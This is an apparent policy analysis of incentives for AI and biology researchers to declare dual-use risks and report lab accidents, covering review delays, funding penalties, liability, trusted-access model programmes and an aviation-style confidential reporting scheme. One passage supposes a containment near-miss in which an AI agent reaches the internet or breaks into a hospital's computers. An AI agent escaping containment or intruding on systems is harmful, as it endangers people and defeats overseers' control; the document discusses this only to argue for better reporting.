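The model leaves out researchers who don't recognise a risk. Stanford's ethics panel identified dual use in eight projects whose leaders hadn't mentioned it, and a bigger penalty would not have made them notice it. Such researchers need to be asked better questions or to have someone else review their work.

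### How well the model fits

Delay is probably the best-supported part of the explanation for why researchers don't report risks. Stanford's review takes a week or two, and all the researchers who answered a survey about it were willing to go through it again. The federal biology panel may take 90 days, and a team that misses a conference deadline as a result may have to wait months for the next one. The comparison suggests that delay matters, but Stanford's researchers had applied for funding that they knew required a review, so they may have been willing to repeat it for reasons other than its speed.

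Fear of being beaten to publication makes a delay seem worse than it is. In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between teams trying to determine the same protein structure. The losing team still received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations, much more than the scientists they surveyed expected. The loss could be larger in machine learning, which moves faster than structural biology. Researchers act on the loss they expect, which a university could reduce by recording the date of a result before sending the project to review.

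Promotion committees count papers and grants, so researchers have little career reason to report accidents. Public databases of ordinary software flaws can name the person who found each flaw, which at least gives a young security researcher something to put on a CV. A journal or conference could give AI researchers similar credit by publishing short, citable accident reports.

Funding is both the largest reward and the largest penalty. When NIH asked its grant holders in 2025 to declare dangerous research, those who did stood to lose their funding, which is close to refusing every declared project. Under the 2026 biology policy, agencies may also treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own. This gives universities a strong reason to look for undeclared projects, but also gives nervous administrators a reason not to look too closely. The federal panel must publish an annual report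 on its recommendations. If the report shows that the panel clears most projects, researchers may worry less about asking.

Fear of legal liability discourages the reporting of accidents in particular, because a report can become evidence. The European Commission tries to reduce this fear by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request, but the exemption doesn't stop the state from passing them to other agencies.

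### Access to restricted models

Trusted-access programmes give approved users a model that the public can't use, or one with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI began one for security work that reduces refusals for people who verify their identity. Signatories of the EU's code must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, but the code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate. Signatories must also publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and can't train on the evaluators' work without permission.

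Such programmes can reward honesty, because a team has to explain its project to get in. In the illustrative model, if access is worth 0.3 and goes only to teams that declare their risks, the net loss from declaring falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Declaring then becomes the better choice even at an audit rate of 10%.

Access also gives a team something to lose. If reporting an accident carried a 20% chance of losing access worth 2, the expected loss would be 0.4. The total loss from reporting would rise to 0.9, and the team would do better to hide the accident at any audit rate the biology policy allows. A provider could avoid this by promising never to end someone's access solely because of a prompt report.

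The older complaint is about how access programmes select researchers. Longpre and colleagues described applicants who never got an answer and a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Rejected researchers can still use ordinary accounts or open-weight models, but they have no programme to report to and no programme access to protect.

### Do strict rules hide risky work?

Opponents of strict rules argue that researchers will respond by describing their work vaguely, moving it somewhere with less oversight, or giving it up. Careful researchers are the most likely to give up a project, and the public may then lose research that would have made it safer.

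There is some evidence for this from biology. In a survey of life scientists by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, published in 2009, about 15% of respondents said that concern about dual use had led them to change what they did, for example by avoiding a project or a collaboration, although no rule required it. Most of the scientists contacted didn't reply, so the true share could be much lower. The result also shows that conscience has some effect without any audit, which the simple model can't explain.

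A better test of strict rules came after 2001, when the US tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change. The number of papers and authors rose, so the rules didn't drive scientists out of the field as a whole. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before, and authors left the field at a higher rate than in a comparison field. The government had also greatly increased biodefence funding, which could explain both the growth and part of the extra cost. A well-funded field could bear this burden, but a small AI lab has no comparable increase in funding to draw on.

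Supporters of clear duties reply that vague rules also deter people, because a researcher who doesn't know whether a test breaks the rules may avoid it or keep quiet about it. They argue that a clear duty, with protection for those who comply, removes that doubt. In American aviation, for example, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about their own mistakes since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in more than two million reports. This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when it is safe to do so, though it doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented.

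The AI field could copy the practice of having one body collect reports and another punish. A government institute with no enforcement powers, such as the UK's AISI, could take confidential reports from labs of any size and publish the lessons without names. It would need to accept reports of near misses, because labs can learn the same thing about containment from an agent that reached the internet and did nothing as from one that broke into a hospital's computers.

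Penalties for late reports can discourage researchers from reporting at all. Under the biology policy, someone who realises in March that a result from January should have stopped the project must either admit the delay or say nothing. If late reports led to the full penalty half the time, the expected loss in the illustrative model would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 5) = 3 for reporting and 0.625 for silence. Agencies could use their discretion to promise leniency to researchers who come forward late on their own, and keep the five-year ban for those who knew they should have stopped and hid it.
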